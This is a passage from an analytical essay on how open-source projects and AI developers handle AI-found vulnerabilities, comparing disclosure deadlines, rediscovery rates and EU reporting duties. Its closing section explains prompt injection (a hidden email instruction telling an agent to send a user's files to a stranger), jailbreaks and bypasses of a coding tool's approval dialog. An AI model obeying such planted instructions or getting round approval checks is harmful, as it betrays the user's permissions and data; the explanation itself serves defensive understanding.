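The new rules also slow reporters down. As Rudra describes them, first-time reporters must send one report and wait until someone confirms that it is in good shape before sending more. Anyone who ignores this may get no reply. Reporters are expected to answer questions within seven days, and if they don't, the team will most likely drop the report. These rules filter out careless reporters and limit the rate of valid reports, without requiring reporters' agreement.

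The kernel's developers have largely given up on secrecy for AI-found bugs. They reason that several researchers tend to find such a bug within a day, so an embargo would mostly delay the fix. The reporter posts the fix on the public mailing lists, with a description that leaves out how to exploit the flaw, and sends the report and reproducer privately to the maintainers. A public fix also goes through automated testing and review that a private one would miss, but attackers can study it before users have installed it.

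The new instructions date from around the start of December 2026, so there is no evidence yet of how well they work. The pressure on maintainers may already be easing. In November Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel project, suggested that the flood of AI-prompted patches might have peaked, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026). I would not read much into that, since the weekly release he was describing was itself large.

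### Firefox: an agreed intake

Mozilla's work with Anthropic in early 2026 is the best-documented example of a project agreeing to receive AI findings in bulk. Anthropic had first tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 could reproduce old Firefox vulnerabilities. The model reproduced many, but it might have seen them in training, so the researchers asked it to look for new ones, starting with the JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs code from websites.

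After twenty minutes the model reported a use-after-free. Three Anthropic researchers confirmed it before the team filed it in Bugzilla, Mozilla's issue tracker, with a description and a proposed patch. By then, the model had produced fifty more inputs that crashed the program.

A Mozilla researcher then got in touch. The two sides discussed how they worked, and Anthropic shared a few more bugs that it had checked by hand. Mozilla then asked Anthropic to send all its findings in bulk without validating each one, even when Anthropic was unsure whether a crash had security implications. Mozilla also explained which kinds of test case it wanted, and Anthropic adjusted what it sent.

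Anthropic went on to scan nearly 6,000 C++ files and submitted 112 reports. Mozilla issued 22 CVE numbers and rated 14 of those bugs high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity bugs it fixed in all of 2025. The other 90 reports covered lesser bugs. Mozilla's engineers began merging fixes within hours of the first reports, and Firefox 148 fixed all 22 vulnerabilities and most of the lesser bugs. Many of the minor findings resembled what Mozilla already gets from fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of unexpected inputs, but the model also found kinds of logic error that fuzzers had missed.

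Anthropic says the Firefox team named minimal test cases, detailed proofs of concept and candidate patches as the three things that made it trust the reports. With these, Mozilla could accept unvalidated reports because checking a crash took little effort. The few bugs that Anthropic had checked by hand also gave Mozilla reason to trust the rest.

Few projects could copy this. Mozilla has paid engineers and an existing process for handling crashes in bulk, and the work still became demanding. After trying an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single release, Firefox 150. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, was optimistic about the result, but he warned other teams that they might have to "reprioritize everything else" (quoted in Willison, 2026), which a volunteer with a day job can't do.

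### Agreeing a pace and a severity

Drawing on this experience, Anthropic has promised in its policy to contact a project's maintainers before sending them a large number of findings, and to try to agree on a pace they can sustain. The promise doesn't cover flaws that attackers are already exploiting. Anthropic repeated it in November 2026, when it acknowledged that its shorter deadlines might put more pressure on maintainers.

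An agreement on pace binds only the sender who makes it, while curl's reports come from many unconnected people. Ten companies that each kept to five reports a week would still send fifty between them. Delaying a report to spare the maintainer also leaves the flaw in software that people are using. Pacing therefore works best for less serious flaws, with the most serious ones reported first.

Anthropic also says it will generally accept the maintainer's view when they disagree about severity, unless, for example, it has credible evidence that attackers are using the flaw. This is sensible, because the maintainer usually knows more about how people use the code. In the batch for curl, Anthropic's analysis had rated one finding medium and 44 low. The maintainers lowered the medium rating to low, agreed with four of the low ratings and decided that the other 40 findings were not vulnerabilities.

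But an overloaded team has a reason to rate flaws as less severe. Stenberg says he aims to decline more claims. Publishing the assessments is a partial safeguard, because anyone can now read curl's lesser reports in its public issue tracker and object to a rating. The team will reconsider if the argument is convincing.

### Opt-in scanning

Some projects want more findings, sooner. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure* that several had asked Anthropic for everything its models found in their code, even without review, which led to OSS Scanner. Under this service, which started on 8 October 2026, maintainers apply to have Anthropic scan their code periodically and send them the results without human review. These findings are exempt from the shorter deadlines in Anthropic's new disclosure policy.

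Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* limits the service to established projects that matter for infrastructure or user security. New projects and most forks (modified copies of existing projects) do not qualify. Anthropic says it built the service for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, so it is not a solution for teams that are already overwhelmed.

curl's first batch shows what an enrolled project can expect.

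| curl's verdict on the 45 claimed vulnerabilities | Findings | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Vulnerability, all rated low | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

Of the 45 reports, 41 described a real problem, which is impressive for bug finding, but they were a poor list of vulnerabilities. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but classed problems as vulnerabilities far too readily. The higher bar that curl had just introduced explains some of the gap between real problems and accepted vulnerabilities. The email also included 23 findings that Anthropic described as ordinary bugs, which the team had not yet looked at when Stenberg wrote. Eleven of the reported bugs were still waiting for a fix.

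The maintainers also had to pace the reports themselves. All the findings arrived in one file, so Stenberg entered each one separately in the issue tracker over several days to ease the load on his team. A weekly limit from Anthropic would have spared him some of this work. He is glad to know about the bugs, but says that curl may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

The same scanner found the serious HTTP/2 flaw before curl enrolled, and the project received it as a single report from a named person. This is only one case, but it suggests that much of a report's value to maintainers comes from someone choosing which finding deserves their attention.

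### Free models and money

AI developers also offer maintainers free use of their models. Through its Claude for Open Source Program, Anthropic gives eligible maintainers and contributors six months of Claude Ultra, a subscription to its models. A maintainer can use a model to reproduce a reported vulnerability, look for duplicate reports or draft a fix. In August 2026 Anthropic set up the Defender Advantage Fund, with $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers secure their projects. SecurityWeek reports that the grants will pay for patching live vulnerabilities, creating reusable processes for scanning and patching, and developing ways to resist whole classes of attack. Anthropic is starting with a few large pilot grants, so most small projects will not benefit directly at first.

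Usage credits cost the donor less than their face value, and they don't free up volunteer maintainers' time. Cash can, by paying someone to handle reports during the workday, but there is much less of it. When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing in April, it committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing to prevent AI driven cyberattacks*. Of the donations, $2.5 million went through the Linux Foundation to the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) and Alpha-Omega, which funds security work in important open-source projects. The Apache Software Foundation, which supports many projects, received the other $1.5 million.

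The $4 million would come to less than $6,000 per project if it were divided equally among the 680 projects that had received Anthropic's reports by November. The foundations don't distribute it that way, and a body such as Alpha-Omega can direct money to the projects that need it most. Still, the sum is small compared with the work the reports create.

Companies that use the software have not filled the gap either. Paying customers kept their support during curl's July pause, which gave any worried company a good reason to sign up, but none did.

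### Who should write the fix

The argument about what bug reporters and maintainers owe each other became public in autumn 2025, in a dispute between Google and FFmpeg's developers. Volunteers do much of the work on FFmpeg, a free library that many browsers, media players and streaming services use to process audio and video. Google's Big Sleep agent had reported a use-after-free bug in FFmpeg's decoder for Smush, a format that the games company LucasArts used in the 1990s. The developers fixed the bug, then complained on X about "CVE slop" and asked whether it was fair for a trillion-dollar company to run AI over hobby code and expect volunteers to clean up. They wanted Google to send patches or money with its reports.

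"Slop" was the wrong word, because the bug was real. It was also easier to reach than the format's age suggests. FFmpeg detects file types automatically and includes the decoder by default, so an attacker could send a Smush file to someone who had never heard of the games. But FFmpeg's developers were objecting to the division of labour, and that objection doesn't depend on whether the bug was real. Searching for bugs now takes little effort, and the company that does it gets publicity for its model, while unpaid maintainers have to do the slow work that follows to the company's deadline.

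The usual reply is that attackers will find the bug anyway, so even an unwelcome report helps the maintainer. Stenberg accepts most of this, though he has good reason to complain. He wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that attackers can easily find as many problems with the same tools, and he has since argued that ignoring real vulnerabilities because an AI found them would betray curl's users.

I think the reply answers anyone who wants the reports to stop. It doesn't answer FFmpeg's main request, because Google could both report a bug promptly and send a patch. If anything, it strengthens that request, because a volunteer has less time to write the fix alone when an attacker is likely to find the same bug soon. The reply is also weak for bugs that no attacker could use, such as most of the 45 in curl's batch.

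Requiring every report to include a patch would go too far. An independent researcher may understand a flaw without knowing the code well enough to fix it, so some real flaws would go unreported. It is more reasonable to expect patches from a company that scans hundreds of projects with a model that can also write code. OpenAI's programme with Trail of Bits, in which paid engineers help write and test the patches, comes closest to what FFmpeg's developers asked for.

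The Linux kernel is moving the same way. In November 2026, its BPF subsystem, which lets small programs run inside the kernel, received more AI-written fixes than bug reports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*. Maintainers still have to review each of those fixes, but they no longer have to write them from scratch.

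## Setting the deadline for making a vulnerability public

A maintainer who accepts a report usually also receives a date on which the finder will publish the flaw, whether or not a fix exists by then. The date gives the maintainer time to ship a fix before attackers can read about the problem. It also makes the threat of publication, on which Schneier's case for coordination rests, harder to ignore. During the wait, however, somebody else may find the same flaw and use it against users who don't know they are exposed. Project Zero announced a shorter window on 13 November 2026, and Anthropic did the same three days later, because both had decided that this risk had risen.

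### The policies compared

Anthropic's new terms apply to reports it sends from 1 January 2027, and older reports keep their 90-day deadline. Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* already uses its new "Full X" rule, under which Project Zero makes a vulnerability public X days after reporting it. X will fall in two steps. OpenAI's policy, which dates from September 2025, has no deadline.

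| Clause | Anthropic (from 1 January 2027) | Project Zero | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deadline | 30 days for critical and high severity, 45 for the rest | 90 days; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 | None |
| Vendor ships a fix early | Publishes then, with full technical details 30 days later | Date stays the same | Usually publishes only with the vendor's consent |
| Vendor wants more time | 14 days on request, if it is making progress | No, apart from rare exceptions | Case by case |
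| Attackers already use the flaw | 7 days, plus 7 if a fix is under way | 7 days | May publish |
| Vendor doesn't reply | Goes to an external coordinator after 15 days; deadline stands | Date stays the same | May publish or tell a third party |
| Severity | Sets the deadline; the maintainer's rating generally prevails | Makes no difference | May publish if the two sides differ materially |

Silvanovich wanted a rule that Project Zero and vendors could both automate. Her team often had to contact a vendor several times about a single bug to agree on whether it was fixed, and it now reports too many bugs to keep doing that. Under Full X, Project Zero still tracks fixes, but a fix no longer affects the disclosure date.

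Anthropic has kept more discretion in its policy. It "aims" to meet its deadlines, "may" extend them and reserves the right to adjust them in extenuating circumstances. In June VulnCheck complained that the older version was inconsistent about when Anthropic would publish. That version had a 90-day window, a 45-day wait after a patch, 14-day extensions and broader exceptions. The new version shortens these periods but keeps the same structure.

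The new deadlines may also cover fewer reports than the announcement suggests, because the exemption for OSS Scanner extends to every AI-discovered finding that no human has reviewed. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, points out that Anthropic did not say which deadline applies to those findings. Most of Anthropic's reports do not go through the outside firms, so most could fall outside the new rule unless Anthropic's own staff review many of them.

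OpenAI usually publishes a vulnerability only when the vendor agrees, but it may publish without agreement if, for example, the vendor is unlikely to act. This spares maintainers from arbitrary deadlines, but a vendor that stalls cannot tell when, or whether, OpenAI will publish anyway. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI was still asking maintainers, researchers and operators how long disclosure windows should run.

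Project Zero's present rule is similar to one it tried in 2020, when it waited the full 90 days before disclosing a bug even if the vendor had fixed it sooner, according to ITPro's *Google’s Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures*. The team hoped that vendors would stop rushing out superficial fixes and get thorough ones onto users' machines. Vendors complained that most users still lacked time to install the patches, according to NetSec.News' *Google Project Zero Adds 30-Day Grace Period to Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. In 2021 the team therefore adopted a "90+30" policy, which gave vendors 90 days to produce a fix and users another 30 to install it before the details came out. The 2026 policy removes those 30 days because Silvanovich no longer believes that they keep anything secret.

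### One bug, dated under each policy

Suppose a finder reports a high-severity bug on 10 January 2027, with no sign that attackers know about it. The vendor either ships a fix on 22 January, twelve days later, or ships nothing.

| Policy | Fix on 22 January | No fix |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public on 22 January; full technical details on 21 February | 9 February, or 23 February with an extension |
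| Project Zero, 90 days | 10 April | 10 April |
| Project Zero's 2021–2026 rule, for comparison | 21 February | 10 April |
| OpenAI | No set date | No set date |

Under Anthropic's policy, the full technical details stay private longer if the vendor fixes the bug promptly than if it doesn't fix it, which rewards the vendor for acting. If the vendor never replies, Anthropic takes the case to a coordinator on 25 January. The coordinator then has 15 days to find someone who can fix the bug, compared with 60 under the old policy, when Anthropic escalated after 30 days and published after 90. CERT/CC already has to choose which cases to take, so the shorter window may be one of the harder parts of the new policy to carry out.

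A dispute over severity can also change the deadline. If the maintainer rates the bug medium and Anthropic accepts that rating, the deadline becomes 24 February. That is 15 days later, which gives a busy maintainer one more reason to rate a flaw lower.

Project Zero does not say what happens to reports that are open when X changes. Presumably each report keeps the deadline in force when the vendor received it, so the January bug would become public on 10 April. A bug reported on 2 February would become public on 3 April, a week before the January bug, despite being reported 23 days after it.

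Full 90 is more lenient than 90+30 toward vendors that fix a vulnerability quickly and stricter toward those that fix it slowly. If a vendor releases a fix on day 12, the details are published on day 42 under 90+30 and on day 90 under Full 90. If the fix comes on day 89, users have 30 days to install it before publication under 90+30 and one day under Full 90.

### How likely a second finder is

The case for shorter windows depends mostly on rediscovery. If other people find a given bug at a constant rate *r* per day, the chance that at least one of them has found it within *t* days is

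1 − exp(−*rt*).

When *r* is very small, this is close to *rt*, so the risk over a 90-day window is about three times the risk over a 30-day window, but both are tiny.

Two studies from 2017 found quite different rates of independent discovery. The RAND Corporation examined 207 exploits that a private research group had written between 2002 and 2016. According to a summary of the results in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* (Clary, 2017), the chance of an independent discovery was under 1% in the first 90 days and 5.7% within a year, and an exploit lasted 6.9 years on average. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) counted duplicate reports of 2,679 serious flaws in Chrome, Android, Firefox and the cryptography library OpenSSL, and found at least one duplicate for 12.7% of them. In Chrome the share was 6.9% after one month and 9.5% after three, and in Android it was 13.9% and 20.2%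 over the same periods.

Much of the difference comes from which bugs each group studied. RAND's group looked for flaws that would stay useful in secret, while Herr and colleagues counted whatever people reported to vendors, which is closer to what AI developers now send. Herr and Ablon's joint presentation, *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), also warned that the time interval examined can significantly change the percentage.

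A constant rediscovery rate fits neither dataset well. A rate that gave Chrome its 6.9% in the first month would give about 19% after three months, twice what Herr and colleagues observed. People find the easy bugs first, and they stop reporting a bug once a fix is out, so the later figures are probably too low. Still, about 70% of the duplicates reported within three months arrived in the first month. If that pattern holds, most of the rediscovery that would happen in a 90-day window would also happen in a 30-day one.

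Evidence from 2026 points to higher rates, but it is rougher. Linus Torvalds complained of "enormous duplication" on the kernel's security list, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026). In April, in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a thread on a public security mailing list, Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026) wrote that different groups were reporting the same kernel bugs within the few days it took to merge a fix. In the same thread, Douglas Bagnall (2026), a developer of the file-sharing software Samba, estimated that "maybe a third" of Samba's valid security bugs had been reported more than once. But a participant posting as ROI AI (2026) had sent a dozen or so reports to a major project and seen "little evidence" of duplicates.

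The two PHP flaws that OpenAI announced in October are a more serious example, because PHP runs a large share of the web. OpenAI says that the security firm Calif found one using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and that another firm, Wiz, independently discovered and reported both.

Benchmarks help explain why maintainers' reports vary. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) gave three publicly available models three attempts to find each of six bugs associated with Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 found three of the six, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none. GPT-5.5's eighteen attempts cost about $61 in total. Newer models have since overtaken all three.

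*HoF-Bench* (2026) tested ten sub-frontier models on vulnerabilities that AI systems had already discovered. Given some context, all ten found the same 21 vulnerabilities, and none found 11 others. Nine of those 11 were in C, the language of curl and most of the Linux kernel. Every model found at least 71% of the vulnerabilities in JavaScript, but the share found in C ranged from 16% to 62% across models.

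*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) measured how consistently a model found the same problem in five identical scans. When a model found a flaw that Snyk's code scanner had also listed, it found it in all five scans 85% of the time. Of the models' reports that the scanner had not listed, 14% appeared in every scan and half appeared in just one. Many of these will be false positives, so the gap overstates how inconsistently models find real bugs. Still, the results fit the idea that almost anyone who looks will find an obvious flaw, while finding a subtle one depends partly on how many scans someone runs.

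All these tests ran models on code with known flaws. They show what a second party could find, but not how often a second party looks at the same code in the same month, so they don't give a value for *r*.

### What a shorter window gains

The table below shows the effect of a higher rate. The first row uses RAND's annual figure. The second uses Bagnall's figure of one third and assumes that the duplicates come within 90 days, although he gave no time period. The last two rows are hypothetical.

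| Assumed rediscovery | Within 30 days | Within 90 days | Difference | Break-even share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5.7% in a year | 0.5% | 1.4% | 1.0 points | 99% |
| One third in 90 days | 12.6% | 33.3% | 20.7 points | 82% |
| Half in 30 days | 50.0% | 87.5% | 37.5 points | 36% |
| Average wait of 5 days | 99.8% | 100.0% | 0.2 points | under 1% |

At RAND's rate, cutting the window from 90 days to 30 removes about one percentage point of risk, which seems too little to justify rushing anyone. At the rate in the second row, it removes about 21. The gain peaks at roughly 38 points, when *r* is about 1.8% a day, and then shrinks, because at very high rates someone else will almost certainly find the bug within 30 days anyway. If kernel bugs really are rediscovered every few days, someone else is nearly as likely to find one during a 30-day embargo as during a 90-day one. The kernel's developers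 drew that conclusion when they decided to treat AI-found bugs as public from the start.

The deadline produces these gains only if it makes the fix arrive sooner. If it doesn't, publication reveals to every attacker a flaw that perhaps none of them knew about. The last column of the table shows how often the deadline has to speed up the fix to be worthwhile.

Take a bug that the vendor would fix on day 60 if it had a 90-day deadline. With a 30-day deadline, suppose the vendor speeds up and ships on day 30 with probability *q*, and otherwise still ships on day 60, after the details have been public for a month. Now count the days on which an attacker knows about the flaw and no fix exists. The two deadlines differ only between day 30 and day 60. With the long one, an attacker knows on those days with some average probability *m*, giving 30*m* bad days. With the short one, the expected number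 is 30(1 − *q*). The short deadline is better if

*q* > 1 − *m*.

At RAND's rate of rediscovery, at least 99% of such vendors would have to speed up for the shorter deadline to do more good than harm. If someone else found half of all bugs within 30 days, 36% of these vendors would be enough.

The calculation is biased towards short deadlines because it counts every second finder as an attacker and assumes that one secret attacker does as much harm as publication. In the 2017 duplicate data, the second finders were people who reported the bug to the vendor, and publication arms far more attackers than a single rediscovery does. But publication also lets users protect themselves by switching off the affected feature. Despite these complications, knowing *r* isn't enough to choose a deadline, because the choice also depends on how many vendors can work faster.

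A bug's severity doesn't help much in predicting whether others will rediscover it. Silvanovich argues that severity affects the damage a bug can do, not the likelihood that attackers will find it, and therefore gives every bug the same deadline. Older data suggest that severe bugs are, if anything, harder to find. Herr and colleagues cite figures from the bug bounty company Bugcrowd, which received duplicate reports for 16.9% of bugs in its most severe category, compared with 28.1% and 25.8% in the next two. Anthropic's shorter window for severe flaws is therefore justified only by the harm they can do. That justification is reasonable, but the same harm makes it more dangerous to publish a severe flaw before a fix exists.

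### How quickly a patch becomes an exploit

A fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. The same formula applies here if *r* is the rate at which attackers turn a known flaw into a working exploit and *t* is the number of days a user takes to install the patch.

RAND researchers found that developing a fully functioning exploit took a median of 22 days, according to Federal Times' *New study on software vulnerabilities could be resource for policymakers* (2017). They measured from the discovery of the vulnerability rather than the release of a patch, but the figure gives a rough idea of how quickly exploits used to be developed. At that rate, a user who installs a patch after a week runs a 20% risk that an exploit already exists, and one who waits 30 days runs a 61% risk. If the median falls to one day, the risk after a week is over 99%.

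Models have made such speeds plausible. Quartz reports that, according to Anthropic, Mythos Preview wrote a working exploit on the first attempt in more than 83% of cases. Silvanovich assumes that attackers need no time at all, and thinks that withholding details after a patch can even endanger users by giving them "a false sense of secrecy".

Anthropic still withholds full technical details for 30 days after a patch. The delay does little against an attacker with a capable model, but Bagnall worries about opportunistic attackers with little skill, who benefit most from ready-made instructions. The delay may still hinder them, and it has little downside as long as administrators don't treat it as permission to postpone the update.

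Bagnall concludes that faster exploits have made it more important to coordinate the release of fixes, even if they have made it less important to keep bugs secret beforehand. When several products share the same flawed code, the first vendor to publish a patch exposes users of all the other products. A strict deadline can help by giving every vendor the same target date.

Attackers may never use a working exploit. Garrity counted 1,061 vulnerabilities credited to AI-assisted discovery in the first half of 2026 and found evidence of attacks using 14 of them, or 1.3%. CyberScoop reports that this matches the rate for all vulnerabilities in the period. The count misses undetected attacks, and the newest models were available for only a few months of the period. Even so, the low rate is a reason to doubt that every additional day of exposure leads to harm.

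### Objections to shorter deadlines

Before changing its policy, Project Zero consulted the vendors to which it reports the most vulnerabilities. They mainly feared that a sudden change would expose unfixed flaws to attackers while vendors were still improving their processes. Silvanovich accepted this concern, so her team will take until January 2028 to reach a 30-day deadline. She still sees some benefit in delay, though that benefit is shrinking.

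Anthropic moves to a 30-day deadline a year earlier, in a single step and with 46 days' notice. Its announcement doesn't mention a similar consultation, although many of the maintainers who receive its reports are volunteers who can't reorganise their work as easily as the companies Silvanovich consulted. To help maintainers, Anthropic offers extensions, tries to include a patch and agrees on a pace before sending a large batch. Even with an extension, the deadline for a serious bug is at most 44 days under the ordinary rule, less than half the current standard window.

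Vendors also told Project Zero that aggressive deadlines distort priorities. A team will fix a bug with a publication date first, even if someone else has reported a worse one without a deadline. This seems likely to become more common as more AI developers set their own deadlines. Silvanovich answers that vendors should eventually fix all reported vulnerabilities quickly, but that goal doesn't help a team choosing between two bugs now.

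The vendors also worried that those who could not meet a deadline would stop trying. Project Zero's gradual schedule is meant to prevent this. Anthropic already faces this danger, because it holds high- and critical-severity reports that passed the old 90-day deadline without being published. It has given the maintainers another 30 days and will then publish under the updated policy from January. Zorz observes that these flaws have already remained unfixed past a deadline three times as long as the new one. A finder that does not publish when a deadline passes also gives maintainers less reason to meet the next one, so publishing the overdue reports may do more for Anthropic's credibility than changing the length of the deadline.

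Some maintainers doubt that embargoes of any length are worth much. Filippo Valsorda used to lead the security team for the programming language Go, where he taught new members that they owed researchers prompt attention in return for insight and confidentiality. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026), he argues that models have made both much less valuable, because attackers can ask a model of their own and the hard part for everyone is working out which findings are real. This supports shorter windows, but if a report no longer contains scarce knowledge, the finder also has less to offer in return for the maintainer's promise to meet the finder's deadline.

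The Atlantic Council, a think tank, wants AI developers to stop treating open-source projects as testbeds and using the results to win business customers. Its argument is more about how many reports a company should send than how long it should wait before publishing, but the number of reports affects how much time maintainers need. Thirty days may be more than enough to handle a single clear report with a tested patch, but not the fortieth report that month.

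The case for shortening disclosure windows is strong where the vendor has paid staff and can update its users automatically. It is weaker for small volunteer projects. Their flaws have probably become just as likely to be rediscovered, but a deadline cannot make an exhausted maintainer work much faster.

### Flaws that take longer than a month to fix

Even a well-staffed vendor can't fix everything in 30 days. Anthropic will agree on a separate timeline with the vendor for software that is hard to deploy, such as critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require changes to a specification or an RFC, one of the documents that define internet protocols. An operator may need to schedule a shutdown before updating a control system. A protocol change has to work between products from different companies, so no company can ship the fix alone.

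Hardware flaws are even harder to fix by a deadline, since a vendor can't send a new processor over the internet. Project Zero made exceptions for Spectre and Meltdown, two families of processor flaws that it helped to disclose in 2018, and it will consider others. It has made only five exceptions in twelve years, and it publishes each one. Silvanovich encourages all vendors to plan for the sudden disclosure of a serious flaw and to prepare protections that don't require a patch, such as temporarily disabling the affected code. This advice is sound whatever the deadline, because an attacker may find the flaw first.

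The PHP case suggests that ordinary software can also need more time when enough people depend on it. OpenAI and its partners spent two months on the response. PHP's maintainers led work on the fixes, while companies such as Cloudflare prepared protections before the announcement. Under Anthropic's new policy, a two-month response would have needed more than the standard extension. OpenAI also asks how to fix older versions of packages that no longer receive security updates, which setting a deadline cannot solve.

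Cryptographic designs fit these policies least well. HAWK, a candidate for a US standard, was a method for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge. In July 2026 Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. Two years of expert review had missed the weakness. Finding it took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in model usage. HAWK's designers withdrew the method the day after Anthropic published the attack, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

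Holding back the result for 90 days would have achieved very little because nobody had deployed HAWK, so there were no users to protect and no patch to wait for. Anyone considering the design also needed to know about the attack before adopting it.

A flaw in a widely used signature scheme would lie in the mathematics, so correcting one program would not remove it. Every organisation that relied on the scheme would have to switch to another and replace its keys, including those built into devices that it can't easily update. That could take years, during which any cryptographer who learned of the general idea might reconstruct the attack. Thirty days would be far too short for the replacement, but the flaw would probably not stay secret much longer than that once everyone who had to prepare was told. Anthropic's policy covers flaws in software and doesn't mention cryptographic designs. The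 closest provisions are its promise to support every affected maintainer when a problem spans many projects, and its right to adjust deadlines when a fix is exceptionally complex.

### Who may know before the public

When a response takes a long time, the responders have to decide whom to tell in the meantime. OpenAI's approach, which it developed from the PHP case, is to inform more groups in five stages. First, maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the bug and test a fix, partly by asking frontier models to find ways around it. The responders then tell organisations that need a head start, such as a Linux distributor adapting the patch to an older release or a security company writing rules to block the attack. They bring in governments next, followed by more distributors and operators once the plans are firm. After the patch ships, they publish guidance and help people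 install it.

When choosing which organisations to tell about a vulnerability early, OpenAI considers what each one can protect, how much time it needs and whether it can keep a secret. The maintainers make the final decision. Some participants receive only signs of an attack to look for in their network logs, while others get a working exploit. The group reconsiders the date for making the vulnerability public if it leaks, attackers start using it or a public patch reveals it.

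Each additional recipient increases the risk of a leak. If 50 organisations each had an independent 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be about 40%. OpenAI warns that "even limited details can reveal a vulnerability", which is in tension with Project Zero's practice of naming the affected product soon after the report. Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, had mixed feelings about that practice when the team introduced it. A product's name is now a more useful clue to attackers, because they can start a model searching the product for bugs the same day, whereas finding the bug used to take an expert months.

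The roughly 50 partners in Project Glasswing, including Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and JPMorgan, originally had to keep what they found with Mythos Preview inside the programme. According to Anthropic, the partners had asked for confidentiality because they feared exposing sensitive findings and becoming targets. But a partner that found a flaw in widely used software could not freely warn its other users. Representative Josh Gottheimer argued in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive that no contract should prevent an organisation from warning others about urgent cyber risks.

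In May 2026, Anthropic changed its terms to let Project Glasswing partners share findings, tools and code at their own discretion with other companies' security teams, regulators, open-source maintainers, the press and the public. Partners must still follow responsible-disclosure norms by allowing reasonable time for a patch and withholding details that attackers could use. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* points out that the partners kept a head start, since everyone else still depended on what they chose to share.

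Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, has required manufacturers of software and connected devices to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They report through a single platform to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. They must also inform affected users. Most of the Act's other obligations start on 11 December 2027.

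Suppose the bug from the worked example is in a commercial product sold in the EU, and Anthropic's report of 10 January includes reliable evidence of attacks. The manufacturer would have to send the authorities an early warning by 11 January and a fuller notification by 13 January. Anthropic would aim to publish on 17 January, or on 24 January if it allowed more time for a fix.

The duty falls on the manufacturer, so an AI developer doesn't take it on by finding a flaw in someone else's product. Finding a flaw doesn't trigger the duty without evidence of attacks, even if the finder has written a working exploit. Volunteers who maintain free software outside any commercial activity are not manufacturers under the Act, and the foundations that support such projects have lighter duties. But a company that builds a volunteer's library into its product has to report attacks on that product, including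 those that exploit the library.

The authorities normally pass a notification on to their counterparts in other countries where the product is available. Under the Act, they may delay this on cybersecurity grounds, including when the vulnerability is still going through coordinated disclosure.

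## Receiving reports of flaws in AI products and models

When an outsider reports a flaw in an AI developer's own product, the developer has to do what it asks of software maintainers when it reports flaws to them. The usual disclosure process works for most of the software around a model, but less well for the model itself, because the model's behaviour comes from training rather than from code that an engineer can correct.

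### Software bugs, prompt injection and jailbreaks

AI products contain much conventional software, such as login pages, mobile apps and the programs that connect a model to a user's files. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) lists the flaws expected there, including SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands in a field meant for ordinary text. Yildirim (2026), in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*, mentions a recent "ethical hack" at OpenAI that exposed several employees' ChatGPT accounts through software vulnerabilities. An engineer can find the faulty code behind such a flaw, correct it and test the correction.

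In prompt injection, an attacker hides hostile instructions in something a model reads. For example, a user might ask an AI agent to summarise their emails, one of which tells the agent to send the user's files to a stranger. If the agent complies, the attacker has exploited the user's permissions without any mistake by the user. Programmers largely solved SQL injection by keeping commands separate from data. A language model receives the user's request and the email as one stream of text, and nobody has found an equally reliable way to separate them.

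A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to withhold. The attacker is usually the user, and the possible victims are people who never used the product. A universal jailbreak works on many harmful questions rather than one.

Developers cannot cleanly patch prompt injection or jailbreaks. They can train the model on the reported example or add a classifier to detect it, but either measure may miss a reworded version, and a stricter classifier also blocks more legitimate security work. Limits outside the model are often more reliable. If an agent has to ask before it sends a file, a hidden instruction does less damage, however it is worded. These limits also have bugs. In its May 2026 bounty rules, Anthropic said it was working on a broad fix for bypasses of the approval dialog in Claude Code, its coding tool, and would probably close new reports of such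 bypasses as duplicates.

A reported flaw can be hard to reproduce because a model can answer the same input differently each time. If an attack succeeds on 10% of attempts, someone who tries it ten times has a 35% chance of seeing it fail every time and may reject a valid report. It takes 29 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. To confirm a fix, the developer would need about 300 failed attempts in a row to be 95% confident that the success rate had fallen below 1%, and this result would apply only to the wording tested.

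Unlike curl's maintainers, AI developers can change a model that runs on their own servers for every user at once, so there is no patch gap. This does not help with models whose weights people have already downloaded.

### Where to send a report

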